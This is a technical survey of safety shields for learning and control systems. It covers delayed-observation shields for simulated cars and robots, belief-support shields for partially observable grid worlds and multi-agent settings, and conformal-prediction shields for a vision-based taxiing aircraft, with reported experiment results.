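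When observations arrived without delay, the shielded car braked once, continuously, until it was out of danger. With longer delays, the shield intervened earlier and over a longer period. It also switched on and off several times during a single approach, because it repeatedly assumed a worst case that then didn't happen. No collision occurred in any of the scenarios, which varied the cars' starting positions and speeds.

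In the second scenario, a car approaches pedestrians at a crosswalk. A state is unsafe when the car is going faster than 2 m/s, is less than 5 m from a pedestrian, and is farther from the crosswalk than the pedestrian is. The rule allows the car to get close to someone at walking pace, so the shield only makes sure it slows down in time. As the delay grew, the shield started braking at greater distances, because late readings lengthen a car's stopping distance.

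Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay, 9 seconds with a one-step delay, 34 with two steps and 119 with three. The intersection shield took 1.5, 13, 48 and 167 seconds for the same delays. Each shield is computed once, before the car drives, so two or three minutes is acceptable. But each of the last two added steps of delay multiplied the time by about 3.5. At that rate, a six-step delay would take well over an hour for the pedestrian case.

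In the pedestrian tests, the car occasionally entered states in which the shield's strategy allowed no action. The researchers attributed this to discretization, the rounding of continuous distances and speeds to the values used in the game. The car never broke the safety rule in the tests, but the proof did not cover those states. Cano Córdoba suggests that a finer model could make such errors negligible, but it requires more computation if it also uses shorter time steps. With steps of 0.25 seconds, a delay of 1.5 seconds is six steps instead of three, and the number of lists of pending actions rises from 27 to 729.

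### What the delay costs a robot collecting treasure

A second experiment measured how much the extra caution reduces useful work. A robot collects treasures in a grid with four dead ends while a child chases it, and the shield must prevent any collision between them. The child moves one cell at a time, partly at random. The robot can move up to two cells in a straight line or three in an L shape, which helps it compensate for the delay. Each figure below is an average over 100 games of 2,000 steps. The 2023 paper reported the results for post-shields, and the thesis added those for the pre-shield.

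| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures: pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures: post-shield, robustness | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Treasures: post-shield, controllability | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Interventions: pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions: post-shield, robustness | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions: post-shield, controllability | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

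With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 33% to 40% fewer treasures, depending on the shield. The first step of delay reduced the total more than the next two combined. At every delay, the robot collected the most with the pre-shield, probably because it could choose whichever safe action best suited its goal. The pre-shield also restricted the robot more often, while the post-shields' replacement actions moved the robot away from danger and so reduced the need for further corrections.

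The choice between the two scores made little difference, since both post-shields chose the same replacement action in most states. Controllability led to somewhat fewer interventions at short delays, but this advantage had disappeared once the delay reached three steps. At least in this grid, these results favor robustness, which takes less computation.

Neither experiment tested how a shield designed for undelayed observations performs when observations arrive late. The results therefore show the downside of making a shield resilient to delay, but not how many collisions that resilience prevents.

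### Work since 2023

The thesis places delayed shields in a more general theory, in which a delayed controller is one whose choices can't depend on the last δ observations. In that setting, Cano Córdoba proves that, among shields with the same delay and memory, the pre-shield from the delayed game is the only one that is correct and interferes as little as possible. The conservatism in the experiments therefore comes from the missing information and the deliberately pessimistic model, and a better algorithm for the same game would not reduce it.

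The thesis also extends the method to shields that store only the last μ pending actions, with μ smaller than δ. This reduces the exponential factor from |A|^δ to |A|^μ, but a state can then be controllable only if it is at least δ − μ + 1 steps from the nearest state outside the winning region. For example, with a delay of three steps and one stored action, the minimum is three steps.

Larsen and Zimmermann replaced fixed steps with continuous time. Their example is a conveyor belt on which a box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each station, and a piston must kick the box when it reaches the last one. The controller can order a kick 13 or 22 seconds ahead. When the box arrives at the drilling station, it is certain to be in front of the piston throughout the period from 20 to 24 seconds later, so the controller orders a kick in 22 seconds. If the box may instead spend 6 to 10 seconds at each station,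 there is no moment when it is certain to be there, and no strategy works. They prove that if the number of pending actions has no limit, no algorithm can solve every such game. With a limit, they can convert the game into an ordinary timed game that existing tools can solve, although this may take doubly exponential time.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) also uses memory, building shields that track past positions to limit acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The paper assumes up-to-date observations, but its synthesis method resembles the one for delayed observations. It solves the game for the simplest limit first and discards the losing states before adding the next limit. On one vehicle grid this took 24 seconds, while the method without this staging had not finished after 60.

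### If a message is later than the maximum, or never comes

The safety proof holds only if the real delay never exceeds δ. Shorter delays are harmless, because the shield can treat a fresh observation as if it were old, though this wastes information. Suppose engineers build the pedestrian shield for a delay of one step, and an overloaded processor holds back an observation for three. The shield then allows for the pedestrian being up to 1 m from the reported position, when the real distance could be up to 3 m. If the observations carry time stamps, the shield can at least detect that the delay is too long.

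Engineers could choose a very large δ to be safe, but this makes the shield more restrictive and harder to compute, and at some delay there may no longer be a winning strategy. In *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023) studied whether a controller can win a safety game at every delay. They proved that each game has a decisive delay, at most exponential in the size of the game, and that a controller that wins at this delay also wins at all longer ones.

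A controller can win a safety game at every delay exactly when it has a safe plan that needs no observations. The longer the delay, the more actions it has to take before its first observation arrives. If it can act safely without observations for any finite number of steps, it can also do so forever. A car that can brake to a stop and is safe once stopped has such a plan, but a drone that needs to know its position to avoid buildings may not.

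If each message reports the full state and at most m messages in a row are lost, the newest observation is never more than δ + m steps old, so a shield built for a delay of δ + m steps is still safe. For example, a car with a normal delay of one step that may lose two messages in a row needs the three-step shield from the CARLA tests. Chen and colleagues cover both bounded message loss and messages that arrive out of order.

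If messages stop altogether, the latest observation eventually becomes older than any delay the shield was built for. The thesis doesn't define what the shield does when reality departs from the model, so engineers have to add a timer that triggers a fallback action such as braking. But the delayed game only ensures that the shield will have a safe action if the next observation arrives on time, so the car may no longer be able to stop safely when the timer runs out. To guarantee a safe stop, the shield would also have to reject any action after which the car could not brake safely without further observations, and this would slow the car even when every message arrives.

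## Grid-world robots that see only part of their surroundings

The shield for the simulated car received its observations late, but each one described the whole scene. A robot whose sensors cover only part of its surroundings may never get a full description, so its shield has to narrow down the current state by combining incomplete readings with a record of past actions. Junges and colleagues worked out how to compute such a shield, and Carr and colleagues tested it on learning agents. Both groups used grid worlds, which are simulated environments where a robot moves from cell to cell.

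### Updating the set of possible states

The shield keeps a belief support B, the set of states the robot may be in. After action a and observation z, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : a can lead to s′ from some state in B, and z is possible in s′ }

An example grid has columns 1 to 4 and rows A to C. The robot starts in 1A, the exit is in 4C, and a trap in 3B catches the robot if it enters or crosses that cell. Each command moves the robot one or two cells in the chosen direction, unless a wall stops it, and the robot can't tell how far it went. Its sensor reports only "trap", "exit" or "nothing".

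| Action | Cells it may have reached | Reading | New support | Is north allowed next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | {1A} | Yes |
| East | 2A, 3A | Nothing | {2A, 3A} | No |
| East | 3A, 4A | Nothing | {3A, 4A} | No |
| East | 4A | Nothing | {4A} | Yes |
| North | 4B, 4C | Nothing | {4B} | Yes |

After the first move, the shield blocks north because the robot might be in 3A, where moving north would hit the trap. If the robot is actually in 2A, the block is unnecessary. Two more moves east put the robot against the wall, which establishes its position without the sensor. After the robot moves north, the sensor reads "nothing", which rules out 4C, so the robot must be in 4B, one move from the exit.

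Any subset of a winning support is also winning, since the same plan works when fewer states are possible, so the shield only has to store the largest winning supports. Two winning supports can combine into a losing one, as they did for the vehicle that could not tell which way to swerve.

### Why the list of possible transitions is enough

The shield must rule out even a tiny chance of hitting the trap, so it can ignore exact probabilities when it checks for danger. Reaching the exit with probability one doesn't depend on them either. The robot only needs to have, from every support it can get into, some sequence of allowed actions with a positive chance of reaching the exit. If it keeps trying, it will get there eventually. In the example, raising the chance of a two-cell move from 10% to 90% would change how long the trip takes but not which actions the shield allows.

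Carr and colleagues therefore compute their shields from only the graph of possible transitions and observations. Extra transitions in the graph can't make a shield unsafe if it only has to avoid certain states, but the graph must be exact if the shield also has to ensure that the robot reaches a goal. For example, if the graph wrongly includes a transition in which a jammed door opens, the shield could let the robot into a room whose only other exit is that door, and the robot would wait there forever.

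### Avoiding danger and reaching a goal

If a shield enforces an avoid-only rule by rejecting only moves that are immediately unsafe, the robot can get stuck with no safe action left. The winning region of Junges and colleagues rules this out, but the robot could still obey the rule forever without doing its job, for example by sitting in a corner that it can't safely leave.

A reach-avoid rule adds that the robot must reach a goal with probability one, so the shield also blocks moves into safe dead ends. The shield keeps the goal reachable but doesn't steer the robot toward it. The guarantee of reaching the goal covers controllers that never permanently stop choosing an allowed action, such as one that picks among allowed actions at random, but it sets no limit on the number of steps.

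Deciding whether a support is winning for such a rule can take time exponential in the number of states. The problem is even harder when a policy only has to reach the goal with at least a given probability, such as 0.99, because no algorithm can always decide whether such a policy exists (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies, 2015, *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*).

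### A billion supports from 37 states

The number of supports depends mostly on how many states look alike to the sensors. Obstacle, a task like the example above, has 37 states and about 1.1 billion supports on a 6 × 6 grid. On an 8 × 8 grid, it has 65 states and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports. These counts are close to 2³⁰ and 2⁵⁸ because each additional cell that looks like the others doubles the number of supports. One version of Rocks, another task, has 331 states but only about 350,000 supports because its sensors distinguish more of the states.

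Junges and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to find simple policies that choose an action from the current reading alone. This avoids going through the supports one by one. The algorithm stores the supports from which each policy wins, then looks for new policies that can switch to earlier ones.

One example is a maze with three passages that look identical halfway down. The middle passage leads down to the goal and the outer two lead down to traps, so a robot should go down in the middle passage and up in the outer ones. No policy based on the sensor reading alone works for both. Once the solver has a policy that wins from the top of the outer passages, it can solve those passages too by having the robot go up and then switch to the stored policy.

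The search may miss some winning supports, which would make the shield more restrictive but not unsafe. In the benchmarks, the search found the largest possible winning region and finished each of the 12 test cases in under 13 minutes. A standard verification tool that worked directly on the supports solved only three of the cases within limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

Another way to avoid listing states is to store facts and reason from them. *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) used a grid in which stationary monsters give off a smell that reaches the adjacent cells. If the robot smells nothing, it can deduce that the cells next to it are safe. The shield, which blocks every move that the robot can't prove safe, protected the robot and improved the policy it learned.

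### Six tasks for learning agents

Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six tasks that Junges and colleagues had introduced. The support counts below come from the earlier paper.

| Task | What the robot must do | What it can't observe reliably | States | Supports | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock and never pick up a dangerous one | A rock's type, until the robot samples it from an adjacent cell | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s |
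| Refuel | Cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | Its position and battery level | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches it | A pursuer outside its viewing range | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 142 s |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner past patrolling robots | The patrols' positions, since their speed varies | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 s |
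| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | A target outside its viewing range and the central corridor | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 s |
| Obstacle | Reach the exit of a maze with traps | Its starting cell and how far each move takes it | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s |

The agents learned with five deep reinforcement learning algorithms. DQN and double DQN estimate the value of each action, while REINFORCE, PPO and discrete SAC directly adjust how likely the agent is to choose each action. The main results are for REINFORCE, which learns from complete episodes. The table gives safety violations for training runs of 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

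| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agents broke the safety rule in 63% of training episodes. With a shield, they never broke it, which follows from the proof because the simulator matches the model exactly. This result confirms that the software works, but it doesn't test how the shield performs when the model is wrong.

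Lack of information was only part of the unshielded agents' problem. In Obstacle, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the sensor reading, the belief support and the list of actions a shield would have allowed. It still did much worse than a shielded agent with only the sensor reading. Another unshielded agent, trained with DQN, could have been in any of several cells. Going south was a good move from some of them and risky from another. The agent valued south at about 784 points and west at 733, went south twice, and hit a trap with a penalty of 1,000. An agent that maximizes its average reward can take such a risk even when it has all the relevant information.

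Shields also helped some agents learn. In Obstacle, an agent choosing actions at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. A learner with the shield therefore succeeded far more often, and learned even faster if it also received the belief support.

In Evade, the shield helped much less. It raised a random agent's chance of reaching the door from about 1% to 8%, but it barely improved the trained agent. Most of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely even without a shield.

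A shield can reduce useful work, as it did in Refuel. The unshielded rover often reached its destination in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shield made the rover turn back to recharge. In very short episodes, the unshielded rover scored higher because the shielded one ran out of time, but the gap closed with longer episodes.

### Training with a shield, then removing it

Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield after training if the shield is too conservative and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. They trained agents with the shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. After a sudden switch-off, an agent has to learn about dangers that the shield had always kept it away from. A gradual switch-off lets the agent experience a few penalties while the shield still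 blocks most unsafe actions.

The gradual switch-off also led to far fewer violations than the sudden one after learning, with 5 against 502. This comparison is fairer than the one between the 27 violations during the gradual switch-off and the 1,867 after the sudden one, because the shield was still active for part of the time when the 27 were counted. However, safety is guaranteed only while the shield is always on. Five violations may be acceptable if the robot only loses a game, but not if it could injure someone.

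### Spending a step on looking

In Evade, the robot can scan the whole grid instead of moving. The model treats the scan as another action, with a more informative observation, so the shield needs no special rule for it. In one run, the pursuer's possible positions had spread so far by step 25 that the shield blocked both south and east, and the robot scanned. A scan narrows the possible positions to the actual one, so the shield may then allow a move that it blocked a step earlier.

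The pursuer can move while the robot scans, so the shield allows a scan only if the robot is safe during that step and will have a safe action afterwards, whatever the result. If the swerving vehicle had been able to look once more first, its support would have been winning.

Kulkarni, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing*, give a small example in which a robot must query sensors to be certain of reaching its goal. Its first move may leave it in state s₀, s₁ or s₂. Action a₀ is right in s₁ but may be fatal in s₂, and action a₁ may be fatal in s₁. With its move, the robot can query two yes-or-no sensors, one covering s₀ and s₁ and the other covering s₁ and s₂. Only the first answers yes in s₀, both do in s₁, and only the second does in s₂, so the answers identify the state. If the first sensor fails and the second answers yes,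 the robot could be in s₁ or s₂, and neither a₀ nor a₁ is safe.

A separate line of research penalizes the agent for each measurement. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020), the agent chooses an action and whether to measure the next state. If it measures, it receives a fixed penalty, and if not, it relies on an estimate. It aims to maximize its rewards minus these penalties. *Act-Then-Measure* (2023) studies a similar setting, in which every measurement is complete and free of noise, and shows that judging an unmeasured action by its most likely result can be arbitrarily inaccurate. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) extends the idea to measurements that do harm later.

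These methods weigh the benefit of looking against the penalty for it, whereas a shield can require the robot to look. Suppose that moving without looking has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a reward of 10. Looking first is then worth 0.01 on average, so an agent that maximizes its return won't look if a measurement reduces that return by more than 0.01. A shield that permits no risk blocks the move until the robot has looked.

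A sensor reading helps only if it rules out some of the states the robot could be in. If perception is so noisy that almost any reading can occur in almost any state, the support hardly shrinks, and a shield of this kind can end up blocking every action.

### Splitting a large grid into parts

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (2025), Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu handle larger grids by computing several small shields instead of one big one. For Obstacle and Refuel, they divide the grid into quadrants. Each quadrant's model also includes the outside cells that the robot can reach in one move, but not what happens after that. If a quadrant doesn't contain the final goal, the goal for its shield is to reach a neighboring quadrant on the way there. Evade and Intercept need 16 parts, one for each combination of the robot's quadrant and its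 opponent's.

At run time, each small shield receives the part of the belief support that lies in its own region. The robot may take only actions that all the small shields allow. For example, if the robot could be in the top-left or the top-right quadrant, the shields for both quadrants must allow an action.

| Task and grid | States in full model | Time for one shield | States in a part | Time for all small shields |
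|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Over 100,000 s | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Over 100,000 s | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The paper describes the gain as two orders of magnitude, but by its state counts the gain is about fivefold. The largest model for which a single shield finished had 10,368 states, and the largest counted model that the new method handled had 49,235. The method also solved Evade on a 16 × 16 grid, where the full model took too long to build, so the full gain may be larger.

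Agents with the small shields had no violations. In the smaller tasks, they succeeded in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with none. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs.

The safety proof shows that no action allowed by all the small shields leads to an unsafe state, but it doesn't show that such an action always exists. If the robot may be on either side of a boundary, the two shields could each allow only actions that the other blocks, leaving the robot with no allowed action.

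### Several robots with separate views

When several robots share a space, whether one robot's move is safe depends on what the others do. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives each robot its own shield, which works from that robot's observations without communication. Every combination of actions that the shields individually allow must be safe.

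Suppose two robots must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only robot 1 can tell the states apart. They can do this if robot 2 always takes the same action and robot 1 matches it or does the opposite, depending on the state. Reversing the roles fails because robot 2 can't tell which state they are in. The algorithm first computes a shield for a central controller that sees everything, then uses a SAT solver to search for a way to divide that shield among the robots that works with what each can see. No algorithm can solve this problem in every case, so this one sometimes reports failure even when suitable shields exist.

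*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024) includes a task in which two robots see only adjacent cells and have to move at every step. Each has a flashlight that reveals the other robot within five cells for one step and then needs to recharge. The paper describes how the robots look, move freely while they can still rule out a collision, and become cautious again as the uncertainty grows. A shield can allow this only if it remembers what the flashlight showed. On a 6 × 6 grid with a recharge time of six steps, the average reward was −24 with shields that had no memory, 30 with shields that remembered one step, and 77 with a central shield. Unshielded robots averaged 84 but had 5.5 safety violations per 100 episodes.

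In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) build local shields with longer memories from a designer's description of which situations may follow one another. In their tests, robots moved at random among obstacles toward their targets. Two unshielded robots on a 4 × 4 grid collided in 73% of runs. Shielded robots never collided, but a very cautious design kept them mostly in place, and both reached their targets in only about 5% of runs. The least restrictive design raised this to 93% when each robot could see two cells in every direction, and to 91% when it could see one. When the robots could see nothing around them, they succeeded in 30% of runs, and in 33% the shield had no action to allow. With three robots on the same grid, the shield had no action to allow in 41% of runs when robots could see one cell away,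 and in 2% when they could see two.

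## A taxiing aircraft that may misread its camera image

The grid-world robots could see only part of their surroundings, but their shields had a complete list of the readings possible in each state. Such a list helps little when a neural network interprets camera images, because the network may occasionally output almost any state. But engineers can measure how often the network is wrong, and a shield can use those error rates.

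A common test case is TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centerline of a taxiway or runway. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline (the heading error). A simple controller then steers to reduce both. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used limits of 8 m, beyond which the aircraft leaves the taxiway, and 35°, beyond which it becomes hard to maneuver.

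Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used a flight simulator to look for the causes of TaxiNet's errors. In more than 4,000 runs with random starting positions, weather and times of day, the aircraft left the runway 9.1% of the time. TaxiNet performed badly in dim early-morning light, at an intersection with another runway, and on clear afternoons because of the aircraft's own shadow. When the researchers repeated the failed runs and gave the controller the true position and heading, the aircraft always reached the centerline and stayed near it, so the network had caused the failures. With one retrained version, the aircraft left the runway in 0.6% of runs, but that version still failed at the intersection.

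Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images. They sorted the headings into three categories, and the network chose the correct one for about 70% of the images. Its accuracy varied from 96% in one category to 52% in another.

### Fifteen states and three actions

Scarbro and colleagues reduce the task to 15 states, which combine five positions (on the centerline, or left, far left, right or far right of it) with three headings (straight ahead, turned left or turned right). At each step the aircraft moves forward, and the controller chooses to go straight, steer left or steer right. The aircraft takes the chosen action with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05, because of wind or a steering error. A run fails if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

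The model gives these probabilities that the next move ends in failure when the aircraft is far left of the centerline:

| Action | Facing straight ahead | Turned left | Turned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Steer left | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Steer right | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A shield that knows the state allows an action if the risk over the move and the five steps after it is at most λ. With λ = 0.3, including those five steps doesn't change which of the nine entries pass.

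Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is far left and facing straight ahead, but the aircraft is actually turned left. A shield that relies on this estimate will allow the controller to go straight, which will almost certainly take the aircraft off the taxiway.

### Turning a guess into a set

Conformal prediction replaces the single guess with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the confidence. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain the most common version in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. It requires a network that assigns a probability to each state, and labeled images held out from training, called calibration images.

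1. Give each calibration image a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where 1 − α is the confidence and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
3. For a new image, include every state to which the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

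For example, suppose nine calibration images have the scores 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.88. For a confidence of 80%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.70, and the set includes every state with a probability of at least 0.30. For 90%, q is the ninth score, 0.88, and the set includes every state with a probability of at least 0.12.

For a new image taken with the aircraft at the far left, the network assigns 0.48 to "facing straight ahead", 0.34 to "turned left", 0.17 to "turned right" and 0.01 to everything else. The 80% set contains the first two headings, and the 90% set contains all three. For 95% confidence, the formula uses the tenth score, but there are only nine, so the set has to include all 15 states. A confidence of 95% requires at least 19 calibration images, 99% requires at least 99, and 99.5% requires at least 199.

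The method works because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when we sort it with the nine calibration scores. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth calibration score, in which case the set includes the true state. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new image would be just as likely to occur in any other order. Independent images from the same source are exchangeable. The network's probabilities don't have to be accurate, although a poor network will produce large sets.

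The confidence is an average over all images. As Angelopoulos and Bates point out, sets that always contain the right answer in 90% of cases and never in the other 10% still have a confidence of 90%. TaxiNet could be wrong at every runway intersection without violating such a guarantee. The confidence also applies to each image separately, so at 95%, an aircraft that processes 30 images will on average have 1.5 sets that leave out its true state, though not every such error leads to a dangerous action.

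### Allowing only what is safe in the whole set

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues allows an action only if the shield for known states would allow it in every state of the set C:

Allowed(C) = ⋂ Allowed(s), over every state s in C

In the example, the shield allows only steering right with the 80% set, because that is safe enough whether the aircraft is facing straight ahead or turned left. With the 90% set, the shield allows no action. Going straight is too dangerous if the aircraft is turned left, steering right is too dangerous if it is turned right, and steering left is too dangerous in two of the three states.

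This shield needs only the calibrated network and a model of how the aircraft moves, not a perception model. Unlike the grid-world shields, which combined each reading with earlier ones, it interprets each image on its own. Even if the previous image showed clearly that the aircraft had turned left, the shield can't use that to rule out "turned right" now.

The shield also ignores future perception errors, because its risk calculation assumes that the aircraft's exact state will be known after the next move. It therefore does nothing to avoid places where the next image is likely to be ambiguous, and it can lead the aircraft into a stuck state, like the vehicle that could not tell which way to swerve.

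### A Turtlebot in place of the aircraft

For their experiment, Scarbro and colleagues replaced the aircraft with a Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo robot simulator. They placed it at random on a simulated taxiway and collected 5,500 camera images, each labeled with the robot's true position and angle. They used 60% of the images to train a new network, 10% to tune the training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

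They then analyzed a model of the shielded system rather than driving the robot with the shield. For the model, they used the test images to count how often each true state produced each set of predicted states. PRISM, a program that analyzes probabilistic models, computed how likely a run of up to 30 steps was to fail, to get stuck, and to succeed by completing all its steps. Each run started on the centerline, facing straight ahead.

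The researchers tested confidences of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995 with risk thresholds λ of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For each combination, they considered a controller that always picks the worst allowed action, one that picks at random, and one that picks the safest. They compared the results with those of a plain shield that treats the network's best guess as the true state.

Raising the confidence lowered the probability of failure and raised the probability of getting stuck. A higher confidence produces larger sets of states, which are more likely to contain the true state, so the shield is less likely to allow an action that is dangerous in it. But each additional state can rule out actions that are safe in the others, until no action is left. Lowering λ had a similar effect because fewer actions passed in each state. At a confidence of 0.95, however, lowering λ reduced failures with only a small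 increase in stuck runs.

The plain shield allowed at least one action in every state, so it could never get stuck. It generally had more failures than the conformal shield, but it completed more runs than the conformal shield at the two higher confidences. At 0.95, the conformal shield got stuck less often than at those confidences and had a higher success rate than the plain shield. Of the three confidences, 0.95 was therefore the most useful in this task, even though it gave the weakest guarantee for each image.

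The low failure rates at 0.99 and 0.995 are partly due to how the experiment treats stuck runs. The model ends a run as soon as the shield has no action to allow, so the run can't fail later. A real aircraft would need a fallback action, and Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another image, stopping, going straight or alerting a person. Stopping on a taxiway may be safe, but going straight would be disastrous for the aircraft in the example if it is pointing left. Since the experiment includes no fallback, it doesn't show how many stuck runs would have ended safely.

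Păsăreanu and colleagues had earlier modeled a system that checked each image against rules for when the network is likely to be right, and 82.1% of the images passed. If an image failed, the system took another, up to a fixed number of times. In their model, each new image had the same chance of passing. That assumption is reasonable for a brief glitch, but not for an aircraft's shadow, which will still be there in the next image.

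### The bound for an aircraft that knows its state

The experiment gives probabilities for one model of one robot. Scarbro and colleagues proved a general bound on the probability of failure within n steps, 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, but it applies only to a machine that always has exact information about its state.

The proof goes step by step. Each allowed action keeps the machine safe with probability at least 1 − λ. If the machine starts in a state with an allowed action and never gets stuck, each safe state it reaches also has an allowed action, so each step multiplies the probability of staying safe by at least 1 − λ. After n steps, that probability is at least (1 − λ)ⁿ.

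With λ = 0.1, the strictest threshold in the experiment, and n = 30, the bound on the probability of failure is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. With λ = 0.2, it is 99.9%. The general bound can't be tightened, because a machine that keeps repeating an action with a 10% chance of failure reaches the bound for λ = 0.1 exactly. Making the shield look further ahead doesn't lower the bound, although it may make a particular machine safer.

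Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 5% over 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.0017 (0.17%). In the taxiing model, the aircraft can't meet that threshold even when it starts on the centerline. The first move has at least a 10% chance of leaving the aircraft turned to one side, and the second then has at least a 5% chance of turning it too far or taking it off the taxiway. The combined risk is at least 0.5%, so the shield could not allow any action at the start.

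### Calibration images from a different way of driving

For the aircraft with a camera, Scarbro and colleagues wanted a more modest guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, any action the shield allows has a risk of at most λ, assuming perfect perception from the next step on. They left both this guarantee and a bound for whole runs to future work.

The difficulty is that images taken while the shield is active are not exchangeable with the calibration images. The calibration images come from an aircraft that drives at random without a shield or, in the experiment, from a robot in random positions. An active shield changes how the aircraft drives, and therefore how often it is in each state.

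Suppose the sets contain the true state 99% of the time near the centerline but only 70% of the time far from it. If 10% of the calibration images come from far away, the average is 96%. If the shielded aircraft spends 40% of its time far from the centerline, the average drops to 87%. The average could also rise, since a good shield should keep the aircraft near the centerline, but the calibration doesn't guarantee that.

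Even if the images were exchangeable, the desired guarantee could fail, because it concerns only the images after which the shield allows an action. Suppose the sets for 95 of 100 images contain the true state. If 30 of those 95 sets are so large that the shield allows no action, it allows actions on the remaining 70 images, but only 65 of their sets, or 93%, contain the true state.

Scarbro and colleagues propose a loop to bring the calibration images closer to the shielded driving:

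1. Calibrate the network on the initial images and build the shield.
2. Drive with this shield in simulation and collect new images.
3. Recalibrate on the new images, build a new shield, and repeat.

They have not tested whether this works. Each recalibration changes the sets, which changes the allowed actions and how the aircraft drives, so the latest images are out of date again. The loop could settle on a shield that matches its own calibration images, but the paper does not show that it must.

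Related research suggests that the concern is justified. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) examines safety filters that use conformal prediction to allow for errors in a model of the dynamics. In its example, a system must keep a quantity x from falling below zero. The model predicts that positive commands raise x, but they actually lower it. Calibration runs that use only negative commands are all safe and yield a safety margin. When x is near zero, the filter uses the faulty model and demands a positive command large enough to satisfy that margin, which pushes x below zero. The model's error for that command is at least twice the margin, because the margin came from runs with no positive commands.

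In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), the same group had proposed a more cautious loop for a car among pedestrians who may react to its driving. The car starts with a safety distance large enough for its first plan and records how the pedestrians behave. Before changing the plan, it adds an allowance for how much their behavior could change in response. This preserves the guarantee with high probability in every round, but it requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react to a change in the car's motion. A comparable limit would be hard to find for the taxiing shield, because adding one state to a set can abruptly remove the last allowed action.

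Another approach is to calibrate each state separately, so that the sets reach the chosen confidence in every state, however often the aircraft visits it. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) describes this method as "inherently robust to changes in class proportions". However, the method tends to produce larger sets and needs more data. The Turtlebot experiment had 825 calibration images, an average of 55 for each of the 15 states. That is enough for a confidence of 0.95, but at 0.99 or 0.995 most or all states would have too few images. The method would have to include those states in every set, and the shield would almost always be stuck.

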